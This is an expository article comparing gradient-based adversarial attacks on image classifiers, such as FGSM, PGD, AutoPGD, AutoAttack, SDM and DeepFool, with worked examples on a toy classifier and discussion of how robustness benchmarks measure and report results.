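# Comparing gradient-based adversarial attacks on deep neural networks, including attacks guided by integrated gradients

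## What an adversarial attack does and how its strength is measured

An adversarial attack slightly changes the input of a machine-learning model so that the model gives a wrong answer. The changed input is called an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original is called the perturbation. Most research concerns image classifiers, where a perturbation too faint for a person to see can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Speech recognisers and malware detectors are also vulnerable.

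A security team may run such an attack to learn what a malicious user could do to its spam filter. Others want to find a model's worst case, which random testing rarely exposes. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a system that fails one time in a billion. Dozens of attacks now exist. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) observe in *AttackBench* that each new attack beats its predecessors in the paper that introduces it, but that the experimental setup changes from paper to paper. Readers therefore need to know exactly what a paper measured before they can judge its claim.

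### The classifier and its gradients

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, called input values, and picks a class. A greyscale image has one input value per pixel, which is the pixel's brightness. A colour image has three per pixel, one for each colour channel, and a table row has one per column. The network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, so the classifier is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative.

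Training also needs a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the true class. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. A gradient-based attack keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, which measures how fast the loss would change as each input value increases on its own. Backpropagation computes both gradients, and each takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The attacker then moves the input in a direction that raises the loss.

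Published comparisons often use four datasets. MNIST has greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels (784 input values). CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 input values). ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, each photograph has 150,528 input values. NSL-KDD is a table in which each row describes one network connection, with a label for normal traffic or a type of intrusion.

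### Discovery, and what the attacker knows and wants

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples for deep networks, and Battista Biggio and colleagues published gradient-based attacks on other classifiers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) summarises the 2013 findings on deep networks. A standard optimisation algorithm reliably found adversarial examples, and on some datasets, including ImageNet, people could not tell the altered images from the originals. Networks with different architectures or training data often misclassified the same altered image. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) fooled an ImageNet classifier by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

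An adversarial example made for one network can also fool another, so an attacker does not always need access to the target. A white-box attack computes the target model's gradients, which requires its architecture and weights. A transfer attack computes the adversarial example on a surrogate, a model the attacker controls, and then tries it on the target. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network that was 92.6% accurate on clean images, allowing each input value to change by at most 8/255 of its range. The basic iterative method, a white-box attack, cut its accuracy to 0.0%. The same method run on a surrogate left the accuracy at 70.3%. The second figure probably overstates the target's robustness to transfer attacks, because the surrogate, unlike the target, was trained to resist attacks. Carlini and colleagues advise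 using a surrogate as similar to the target as possible.

Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts the class the attacker chose. Results depend a good deal on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report them for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one. Some untargeted evaluations also use targeted searches. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) steer some runs towards each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn, but count any resulting misclassification as a success.

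### Four sizes, worked out on a classifier with two inputs

Researchers use four measures of size to define a "small" perturbation. The L0 size is the number of input values changed, the L1 size is the sum of the absolute changes, the L2 size is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the L-infinity size is the largest absolute change to any single value.

A classifier small enough to work through by hand shows how they differ. It has two classes and two input values, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and its margin is

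m(x) = 3·x1 − 4·x2 + 0.8

At x = (0.6, 0.4) the margin is 1.8 − 1.6 + 0.8 = 1.0, so the classifier is right. Softmax gives the true class a probability of 73%, so the cross-entropy loss is 0.31. The margin is linear, so its gradient is (3, −4) everywhere. The gradient of the loss at this point is (−0.81, 1.08), which points in the opposite direction. To cause an error, the attacker has to reduce the margin by 1.0 by lowering x1, raising x2, or both.

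Under the L-infinity norm, each value may change by up to e. Changing both values by e gives the same L-infinity distance as changing only one, so the strongest attack lowers x1 by e and raises x2 by e. The margin falls by 3e + 4e = 7e and reaches zero at e = 1/7.

An L2 constraint limits the perturbation's Euclidean length, and the margin falls fastest in the direction opposite its gradient. The gradient's length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so each unit of distance in that direction reduces the margin by 5. The boundary is therefore 1/5 away, and the perturbation that reaches it is (−0.12, +0.16).

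The L1 norm adds the sizes of the changes to x1 and x2. Raising x2 by one unit reduces the margin by 4, while changing x1 by one unit reduces it by only 3, so the smallest attack changes only x2, raising it by 1/4.

Under L0, changing one value is enough, either by raising x2 from 0.4 to 0.65 or by lowering x1 from 0.6 to 0.27. The size of the change does not affect L0, as long as the value stays within its range.

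All these perturbations bring the margin to exactly zero, and the slightest further push makes it negative. Measured in all four ways, they look like this:

| Perturbation (x1, x2) | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest in L-infinity: (−0.143, +0.143) | 2 | 0.286 | 0.202 | **0.143** |
| Smallest in L2: (−0.12, +0.16) | 2 | 0.280 | **0.200** | 0.160 |
| Smallest in L1, also smallest in L0: (0, +0.25) | **1** | **0.250** | 0.250 | 0.250 |

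For any linear classifier, the size of the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights for L-infinity, by the Euclidean length of the weight vector for L2, and by the largest absolute weight for L1, provided the perturbed input stays within the allowed range. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the L-infinity case on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The exact worst perturbation of size 0.25 raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

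They also used the sum of weights to explain why imperceptible changes can be enough to change the classification. The sum grows with the number of inputs, while the L-infinity size of the change does not. For example, a linear classifier could have the same margin of 1.0 but 3,072 inputs, as in a CIFAR-10 image, and an average absolute weight of only 0.1. Its absolute weights sum to 307, so changing each input value by 0.0033 is enough to reach the boundary. That is less than 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

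### Two optimisation problems

An attacker can ask for the most damage at a given size, or for the smallest size that does any damage. Write x for the input, y for its true class, δ for the perturbation, and "size" for whichever of the four measures applies. A fixed-budget attack tries to solve

maximise loss(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to size(δ) ≤ ε and every value of x + δ staying in range,

where ε is the budget. The loss stands in for the error itself, which jumps from "right" to "wrong" and so has no useful gradient. A minimum-perturbation attack tries to solve

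minimise size(δ) over δ, subject to the model misclassifying x + δ and every value of x + δ staying in range.

Both problems have exact answers on the two-input classifier. With an L-infinity budget of 0.10, the lowest margin an attacker can reach is 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3, so no attack succeeds. With a budget of 0.15, the lowest margin is −0.05, so the best attack succeeds. The answer to the second problem is 1/7, the budget above which an attack can succeed.

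Because a deep network is not linear, solving either problem exactly is usually intractable, as Dong and colleagues note, so every practical attack is an approximation. FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD approximate the first problem, while DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack approximate the second. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation. If it finds an adversarial example at distance 0.05, the smallest perturbation is at most 0.05, but a better attack might find one at 0.02.

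### Success rate, robust accuracy and the robustness curve

Evaluators usually score fixed-budget attacks by attack success rate, the share of tested inputs for which the attack causes a misclassification. The corresponding measure for the defender is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack at a given perturbation size. Evaluators usually score minimum-perturbation attacks by the mean or median size of the perturbations found. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) calls these success criteria incompatible because a success rate at one budget can't be converted into a median perturbation size, or vice versa.

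The robustness curve plots robust accuracy against perturbation size, so it shows both the robust accuracy at a given budget and the median smallest perturbation. Suppose an attack on five test images finds smallest perturbations of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.09 in the L-infinity norm, where the 0 means that the model misclassifies the unperturbed image. The curve starts at the clean accuracy of 80% and drops by 20 percentage points at each of the other four distances, reaching zero at 0.09. At a budget of 0.03, robust accuracy is 40%. The median, 0.02, is the size at which the curve falls below 50%.

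A minimum-perturbation attack gives the whole curve from one run, since the evaluator only has to sort the distances. A fixed-budget attack gives one point per run, or needs a search over budgets for every input. Measuring the whole curve is worth the extra work because the ranking of two models can change with perturbation size. Dong and colleagues found that one defended CIFAR-10 network was more robust than another at an L-infinity size of 0.05 but less robust at 0.15.

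The success rate can be counted in two ways. In the five-image example, the model is wrong on three images at a budget of 0.03. Cinà and colleagues count all three, which gives a success rate of 60%, and under their definition robust accuracy is one minus the success rate. For untargeted attacks, Dong and colleagues count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, which gives two out of four, or 50%. Neither convention is wrong, but the first counts the model's ordinary mistakes as attack successes. The difference grows as clean accuracy falls, so a comparison across models should state which convention it uses.

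Leaving out the perturbation size is a bigger omission. On the two-input classifier, the best attack fails at 0.10 and succeeds at 0.15, so its success rate is 0% at one size and 100% at the other. Carlini and colleagues write that without a size limit, every attack should eventually reach 100%, if only by replacing the image with a picture of something else. The task stops making sense long before that. At an L-infinity size of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey, and no classifier can do better than guess. The size at which people stop recognising the picture depends on the data. They can often still read an MNIST digit at 0.3, while 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. Reports on attacks without a size limit should therefore give the perturbation size the attack needed, since a success rate of 100% is expected.

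*RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of defended models, notes that even a properly stated robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because the attack may have missed some adversarial examples. A high robust accuracy can therefore result from a weak attack as well as from a strong model.

### Sizes in different norms and scales

In the table above, the smallest perturbation is 0.143 in L-infinity and 0.200 in L2. Both figures are exact optima for the same classifier at the same point, but they are measured in different norms, so the smaller figure does not mean that the L-infinity attack is better.

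The differences between these norms grow with the number of inputs. Scionis and colleagues evaluate CIFAR-10 models at the usual budgets of 8/255 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 has an L2 size of 1.74 and an L1 size of 96, far over both other budgets. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the L2 budget but is about 16 times the L-infinity budget. The L-infinity and L2 budgets each permit changes that the other forbids, so success rates under the two measure different things.

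Scaling causes quieter errors. Some code represents pixels from 0 to 1 and some from 0 to 255, which turns 1/7 into 36.4. That is easy to convert once noticed, but other cases are harder:

- Goodfellow and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 result at size 0.1, on preprocessed images whose values have a standard deviation of about 0.5. The 0.1 is not a tenth of the brightness range.
- On ImageNet, Dong and colleagues divide the L2 size by the square root of the number of input values. Their budget of √0.001, about 0.03, looks a hundred times stricter than the L2 budget of 3.0 that Scionis and colleagues use. For a 224-by-224 colour image it comes to 12.3 in ordinary L2, four times looser.
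- Carlini and Wagner count L0 in pixels, so a change to all three colour channels of one pixel counts once. Counted in input values it is three.

Tables of mixed data are the worst case, because each column has its own units. If x1 in the two-input example is recorded on a scale from 0 to 10, its weight becomes 0.3 and the classifier behaves exactly as before, but the smallest L-infinity perturbation rises from 1/7 (0.143) to 1/4.3 (0.23). No single conversion factor links the old sizes to the new ones, since only one column changed. The best direction of attack changes too. Both inputs used to move by 0.143 of their range, but now x1 moves by 0.023 of its range and x2 by 0.23. A perturbation size on NSL-KDD therefore means little unless the reader knows how the columns were scaled.

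### Adversarial training

The standard defence is to train the network on attacked inputs. At each step, the trainer attacks the current batch and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes this as two nested problems. The inner one is the fixed-budget problem of finding the permitted perturbation that gives the highest loss on each input, and the outer one is choosing the weights that minimise the average of those losses. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained with a fast single-step attack on MNIST, which cut the error rate under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Using a stronger attack in training, Mądry and colleagues reached 89% robust accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. Among the 20 CIFAR-10 models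 that Scionis and colleagues tested in 2026, the best had 67.8% robust accuracy at an L-infinity size of 8/255.

Training against attacks is slower and usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. The protection also depends on the attack's norm. The two models that tie for that 67.8% were both trained against L-infinity attacks. One of them keeps 70.3% accuracy at an L2 size of 0.5 but only 10.4% at an L1 size of 12.

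## Attacks within a fixed perturbation size: FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD

FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD use the gradient of the loss to perturb an input within a fixed size limit. They differ in how many steps they take and where they start.

### FGSM

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) by treating the loss as linear near the input. Write g for the gradient of the loss at x, with one entry for each of the n input values. For a small perturbation δ,

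loss(x + δ, y) ≈ loss(x, y) + g1·δ1 + g2·δ2 + … + gn·δn

Under an L-infinity budget of ε, each δi can lie anywhere between −ε and +ε whatever the others do, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. The best choice is +ε where gi is positive and −ε where it is negative, which gives

adversarial example = x + ε·sign(g)

Under the approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries. FGSM needs one forward pass and one backward pass, or two queries if each pass counts as a query.

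On the two-input classifier from the previous section, the gradient's signs are (−1, +1), so FGSM lowers x1 and raises x2 by the same amount. With a budget of 0.10, it moves the input from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is 0.3, and the attack fails. With a budget of 0.15, it reaches (0.45, 0.55), where the margin is −0.05, and the attack succeeds. Both results match the best possible attacks worked out earlier because the classifier is linear.

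Under an L2 budget the best step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length ε.

Deep networks are not linear, but FGSM worked well on the first ones Goodfellow and colleagues tried. On MNIST, with a perturbation size of 0.25, it gave a shallow softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%. The deeper network mentioned earlier, which had an error rate of 89.4%, had an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On preprocessed CIFAR-10 images, with a perturbation size of 0.1, a similar network had an error rate of 87.15%.

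ImageNet was harder to attack with FGSM. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio attacked an Inception v3 network on all 50,000 validation images. FGSM halved the network's accuracy at the smallest size they tried, 2 on the 0–255 brightness scale, but increasing the size to 32 made little further difference to accuracy. A survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), likewise gives error rates of only 63–69% across that range. Accuracy approached zero at size 128, but people could not recognise those images either.

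### Why a bigger single step can do worse

A curved term added to the two-input classifier shows why a larger budget may not help:

m(x) = 3·x1 − 4·x2 + 0.8 + 12·(x2 − 0.4)²

At (0.6, 0.4) the new term and its slope are both zero, so the margin is still 1.0 and FGSM moves both values by ε in the same directions as before. The attack succeeds at ε = 0.3, where the margin is −0.02, but fails at ε = 0.4, where the margin is +0.12. Raising x2 lowers the margin only for about the first 0.17 and then increases it, and FGSM overshoots because it uses only the slope at the starting point.

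The same thing happens on real networks. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) attacked Inception v3 with perturbation sizes from 1 to 40 on the 0–255 scale. FGSM's success rate fell at large sizes, while attacks that took many small steps soon reached 100%. The researchers attributed the fall to the linear assumption breaking down far from the original image.

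### The basic iterative method

Kurakin and colleagues' remedy was to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Their basic iterative method starts at x(0) = x and repeats

x(t+1) = clip[ x(t) + α·sign(g(t)) ]

where α is the step size and g(t) is the gradient of the loss at x(t). The clip operation returns every input value to within ε of its original and to its allowed range. Some papers call the method I-FGSM or BIM.

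On the curved classifier with ε = 0.4, four steps of 0.1 with the basic iterative method reduce the margin from 1.0 to 0.42, 0.08, −0.18 and then −0.52. The second step moves x2 too far, so its gradient changes sign and the third step reduces x2. The method succeeds at a perturbation size where FGSM fails.

Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel value by 1 out of 255 per step and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, just enough to reach the maximum perturbation ε. On random samples of 102 ImageNet images, the method reduced Inception v3's accuracy to 12.7% at ε = 4, compared with 33.3% for FGSM. At ε = 16, accuracy was 28.4% with the method and 36.3% with FGSM. A targeted variant, which steps towards the class the network gives the lowest probability, reduced accuracy to 1.0% at ε = 16.

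Dong, Liao and colleagues got a very different result with the basic method, fooling the network on all 1,000 images in ten steps with the same architecture and the same perturbation size of 16. The difference must come from the code or the trained weights. Their choice of images cannot explain it, since they kept only images that the networks already classified correctly, which should make the attack harder if anything. A success rate copied from another paper is therefore a poor substitute for running the attack again.

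Perturbations made in more steps are also more easily disrupted. When Kurakin and colleagues printed the size-16 images and photographed them with a phone, the network correctly classified 49.0% of the basic iterative method's images and 36.4% of FGSM's.

### Adding momentum

Dong, Liao and colleagues replaced the current gradient with a running total of past ones. At each step the attack updates the total G and moves along its sign:

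G(t+1) = μ·G(t) + g(t) / (sum of the absolute entries of g(t))

x(t+1) = x(t) + α·sign(G(t+1))

Raw gradients vary a lot in size from step to step, so the division gives each one equal weight. With μ = 0, the method reduces to the basic iterative method. The researchers used μ = 1 and ten steps of size α = ε/10, so the total perturbation cannot exceed the budget ε.

Adding momentum to the basic iterative method hardly changes its success rate in white-box attacks. Across four ImageNet networks, with a perturbation size of 16, FGSM succeeded on 55.3–72.9% of images, the basic iterative method on 98.6–100%, and the momentum version on 98.5–100%. Momentum helps in transfer attacks, which a later section covers.

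### PGD

Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point within the budget and then repeats

x(t+1) = project[ x(t) + α·sign(g(t)) ]

Projection moves a point that has left the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. Under an L-infinity limit, this is the same as clipping. Under an L2 limit, the attacker takes a step of length α along the gradient, then shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer than that.

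For L-infinity attacks, PGD differs from the basic iterative method only in its random start, but the name PGD is used loosely and doesn't always imply one. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes PGD as starting from either the original input or a random point nearby. A comparison that lists both methods should say whether its PGD uses a random start, because without one the two methods may differ only in their settings.

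Because PGD starts from a random point, it can be run several times and the best result kept, whereas the basic iterative method gives the same result every time. To find out how much restarts help, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at local maxima of the loss that were far apart but had very similar values. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher ones.

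Results on their MNIST network, which they trained against PGD, show how much extra computation helps an attack at perturbation size 0.3. The query counts are calculated as if every run went to its full length.

| Attack | Steps | Runs | Queries per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 2 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 80 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 200 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 1,600 | 90.4% |
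| PGD | 100 | 20 | 4,000 | 89.3% |

On their CIFAR-10 network at size 8/255, robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

The gap can be much wider. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples at large perturbation budgets, the networks learned to handle those particular examples but had no robustness to PGD. An evaluation that used only FGSM would not have revealed this.

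### Step size, number of steps and restarts

The steps must add up to enough distance to cross the permitted region. The edge is ε away from the original input, but an attack that starts at a random point may have to move up to 2ε to reach the best value on the opposite side. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses 40 steps of 2ε/40 each, which total exactly 2ε. Mądry and colleagues' 20 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 total five times ε, which leaves plenty of distance for the attack to reverse direction.

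Beyond that point, the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on four adversarially trained networks, using seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss levelled off after a few steps unless the step size was very small, and very small steps did not reach a higher final loss. In a wider test of three step sizes on 43 models, ε/4 most often gave the lowest robust accuracy. This is the familiar step size of 2/255 at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

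Restarts are the other way to use more computation. In the MNIST table, 20 runs of 40 steps lowered accuracy by 1.4 points more than one run of 100 steps, but took eight times as many steps in total.

### The loss

All the attacks so far maximise cross-entropy, which has two weaknesses. The first is that cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, whereas the classifier makes an error only when another class has a higher probability. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give an example with two perturbed versions of one image. In one, the true class has a probability of 30.3% and no other class exceeds 20.2%, so the classifier is right, with a loss of 1.196. In the other, the true class has 34.7% but a wrong class has 57.5%, so the classifier is wrong, even though the loss is lower, at 1.057.

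The second weakness is numerical. When the model is nearly certain of the true class, the gradient of cross-entropy is close to zero, and computer arithmetic can round it to exactly zero. Multiplying both logits of the linear two-input classifier by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, but it raises the margin at the starting point to 1,000. The computed probability of the true class is then exactly 1, so the gradient is zero and FGSM has no direction to move in.

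One alternative is the logit difference, the highest other logit minus the true class's logit. This is the negative of the margin, so it is positive exactly when the model is wrong, and it does not flatten out as confidence grows. It comes from the Carlini-Wagner attack, and papers that list "C&W" under an L-infinity budget often mean PGD with this loss. Croce and Hein proposed another, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which divides the logit difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Suppose a classifier gives the true class a logit of 5 and two other classes 3 and 1:

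| Loss | Logits 5, 3, 1 | Logits 5,000, 3,000, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.143 | 0 |
| Logit difference | −2 | −2,000 |
| Difference-of-logits ratio | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Scaling the model's logits does not change the ratio. The ratio needs at least three classes and its targeted version at least four, so neither works on a tabular dataset with only two labels, such as normal and malicious traffic.

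The choice of loss can determine how robust a model appears. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 model with 81.3% clean accuracy. An attack using cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.7%, which looks like near-perfect robustness, but an attack using the targeted ratio loss reduced it to 41.2%.

### AutoPGD

Croce and Hein's AutoPGD (APGD) removes the choice of step size. It starts with a very large step of 2ε, so that it can explore the whole permitted region, and adds some momentum. At set checkpoints it decides whether to halve the step. For a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. AutoPGD halves the step if either condition holds:

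- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size did not change there.

After halving the step size, the search resumes from the best point so far. The user chooses only the loss and the total number of steps. Choosing more steps lengthens the exploration phase, so the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run can differ from a 100-step run.

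With cross-entropy, AutoPGD beat the best of six hand-set versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models. With the logit difference it won on 37, and with the ratio on 35. Most of its losses were on models with gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The average robust accuracies across the 43 models show how much each choice matters (lower means a stronger attack):

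| Attack | Cross-entropy | Logit difference | Difference-of-logits ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| AutoPGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy lowered the average by 4 to 5 points, while switching to AutoPGD lowered it by 1 to 2. If there is time to improve only one part of a PGD evaluation, the loss is the better choice. The ratio was also safer than the logit difference, because on individual models it was at most 5 points worse and up to 21 points better. For models trained against L2 attacks, the choice of loss made little difference.

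### AutoAttack

No single attack worked on every model, so Croce and Hein combined four into AutoAttack:

- AutoPGD on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 steps.
- AutoPGD on the targeted ratio, with 100 steps towards each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
- FAB, a minimum-perturbation attack, aimed at the same number of classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

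The two AutoPGD attacks use up to 200 and 1,800 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks in the ensemble fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 published models. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from an evaluation with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

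The mixture helps because individual attacks can fail on particular models. Cross-entropy AutoPGD left one CIFAR-10 model with 89.5% accuracy, while the targeted ratio version reduced it to zero. On another model, FAB found no adversarial examples, and Square Attack did better than both versions of AutoPGD. Square Attack was also the strongest attack in the mixture on eight of the nine MNIST models and tied for strongest on the ninth. The targeted ratio version was the most reliable overall, never more than 12 percentage points behind the best attack, while the cross-entropy version was up to 89 points behind.

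These results are also relevant to Mądry and colleagues' conjecture. AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy of their models by only 1.1 points on MNIST and 3.0 points on CIFAR-10, so PGD had estimated the robustness of those two models fairly accurately, which it failed to do for many later defences.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. A later section covers newer ensembles that compete with it on computation. Papers still tend to report AutoAttack alongside older attacks. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) lists FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, C&W and AutoAttack. Other papers use a reduced version, such as *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), which leaves out FAB as too weak to matter and tests on a quarter of the images. Its accuracies are about 0.5% above the public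 leaderboard's, which is enough to reverse the order of two closely ranked models.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every model it lists and accepts results from attacks that researchers have adapted to a particular model. It records the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

In April 2026, a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues led the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity perturbation size of 8/255. It had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, after training with 300 million additional synthetic images. The second-ranked model added an operator called MeanSparse to the same network. Its robust accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack, but 73.10% under an adapted version of AutoPGD that replaces the operator with an approximation when computing gradients.

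The RobustBench table for CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern. The leading model had a clean accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%. The robust accuracy of the second-place MeanSparse model fell from 44.78% under AutoAttack to 42.25% under the adapted attack.

Sorting by the AutoAttack column puts a different model first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) sorts this way and names the MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10. The top models are far from typical. Across the 98 CIFAR-10 models it analyzes, robust accuracy at 8/255 averages 53.4%, and clean accuracy averages 7.6 points below that of ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture.

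### SDM

Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), which Liu, Hu and colleagues published in May 2026, aims to make a single gradient attack more effective. It tries to maximise the probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the true class. Like the logit difference used in earlier work, this quantity is positive exactly when the model is wrong, so SDM is new in the order of its search rather than in its goal.

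SDM splits its steps into five stages, each starting where the last one ended. The first stage only lowers the true class's probability. The other four maximise a ratio that also lowers the probabilities of the second to fifth most probable classes in turn, so that more probability can go to the leading wrong class. Longer runs repeat all five stages.

Liu and colleagues compared attacks on ResNet-34 models trained with four kinds of adversarial training, using an L-infinity perturbation size of 8/255. Each attack had 500 steps in total. On CIFAR-10, SDM had an average success rate of 54.3%, compared with 52.5% for C&W, 50.1% for AutoPGD and 49.3% for PGD. AutoAttack reached 54.6% on the same models. Over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 together, SDM came within 0.25 points of AutoAttack with 15–20% of the computation.

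SDM saved more time on ImageNet. Against one large transformer network, it succeeded on 70.3% of images in 3.1 hours, while AutoAttack succeeded on 70.5% in 112 hours. Both rates include the 21.4% of images that the network misclassified without any attack. Replacing AutoPGD with SDM inside AutoAttack raised the ensemble's average success rate on the CIFAR models by 0.41 percentage points.

SDM's advantage depends on the perturbation size. Liu and colleagues write that it was the strongest attack at every size they tested, but in their results AutoPGD was slightly ahead at large sizes. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, for example, AutoPGD succeeded on 92.93% of images and SDM on 92.63%.

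SDM also brings back some of the tuning that AutoPGD removed, because the user has to divide the steps into cycles and stages. With only ten steps against one CIFAR-10 model, SDM succeeded on 52.8% of images using five stages of two steps and 48.2% using two stages of five. With 50 steps, Liu and colleagues got almost identical results from all the divisions they tried. They chose their recommended settings on some of the same models they used for the comparison, which may make SDM look slightly better than it is in short runs.

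## Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation: DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and their successors

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for the smallest perturbation that makes the model wrong. This is harder than PGD's task, as *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) explains. PGD can enforce its size limit by shrinking any perturbation that is too large, but there is no such formula for moving an input into the region where the model is wrong. The attacks below differ mainly in how they handle this difficulty.

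### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started from the linear classifier, which has an exact answer. If the margin at x is m(x) and its gradient is w, the smallest L2 perturbation that reaches the boundary is

δ = −m(x)·w / (length of w)²

On the two-input classifier, the formula gives the exact answer, (−0.12, +0.16), of L2 size 0.2, in one step.

On a deep network, DeepFool treats the margin as linear around the current point, takes this step, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the predicted class changes. On the curved classifier from the previous section, the first step reaches (0.48, 0.56), where the margin is still 0.307, and the second reaches (0.378, 0.565), where it is 0.0004.

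Further steps get closer to the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02 to cross it. Even before this scaling, the perturbation is slightly too large. Its L2 size is 0.277, while the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary, (−0.236, +0.109), has size 0.260. Each DeepFool step is the shortest one from the current point, and nothing pulls the search back towards the original input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and may miss the optimum.

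With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with every other class and steps towards the nearest one. The estimate is the gap between the current class's logit and the other class's logit, divided by the length of the gap's gradient. The class with the second-highest logit is not always the nearest. If its logit trails by 1 and the gradient has length 2, the estimated distance is 0.5, while a class that trails by 2 with a gradient of length 10 is 0.2 away. DeepFool therefore computes a separate gradient for each class at every step.

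Under L-infinity, the step changes each input value by the gap divided by the sum of the absolute gradient entries, with the sign of that value's gradient entry. On the two-input classifier, this gives a change of 1/7 per value, which is again the exact answer.

The published DeepFool algorithm stops when the model's prediction changes from its original one, even if the original was wrong. An image that the model already misclassifies therefore gets a positive distance, where most later attacks record zero. The published algorithm also does not keep input values in range, so the user has to add clipping.

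Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give no success rates, because DeepFool runs until the class changes. Instead, they divide the L2 norm of each perturbation by the L2 norm of the image and report the average. This ratio is the same whether pixels range from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, but subtracting a mean image first would change it. The L-BFGS column shows results for the optimisation attack that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013.

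| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 20% | 100% | 25% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 11% | 39% | 12% |
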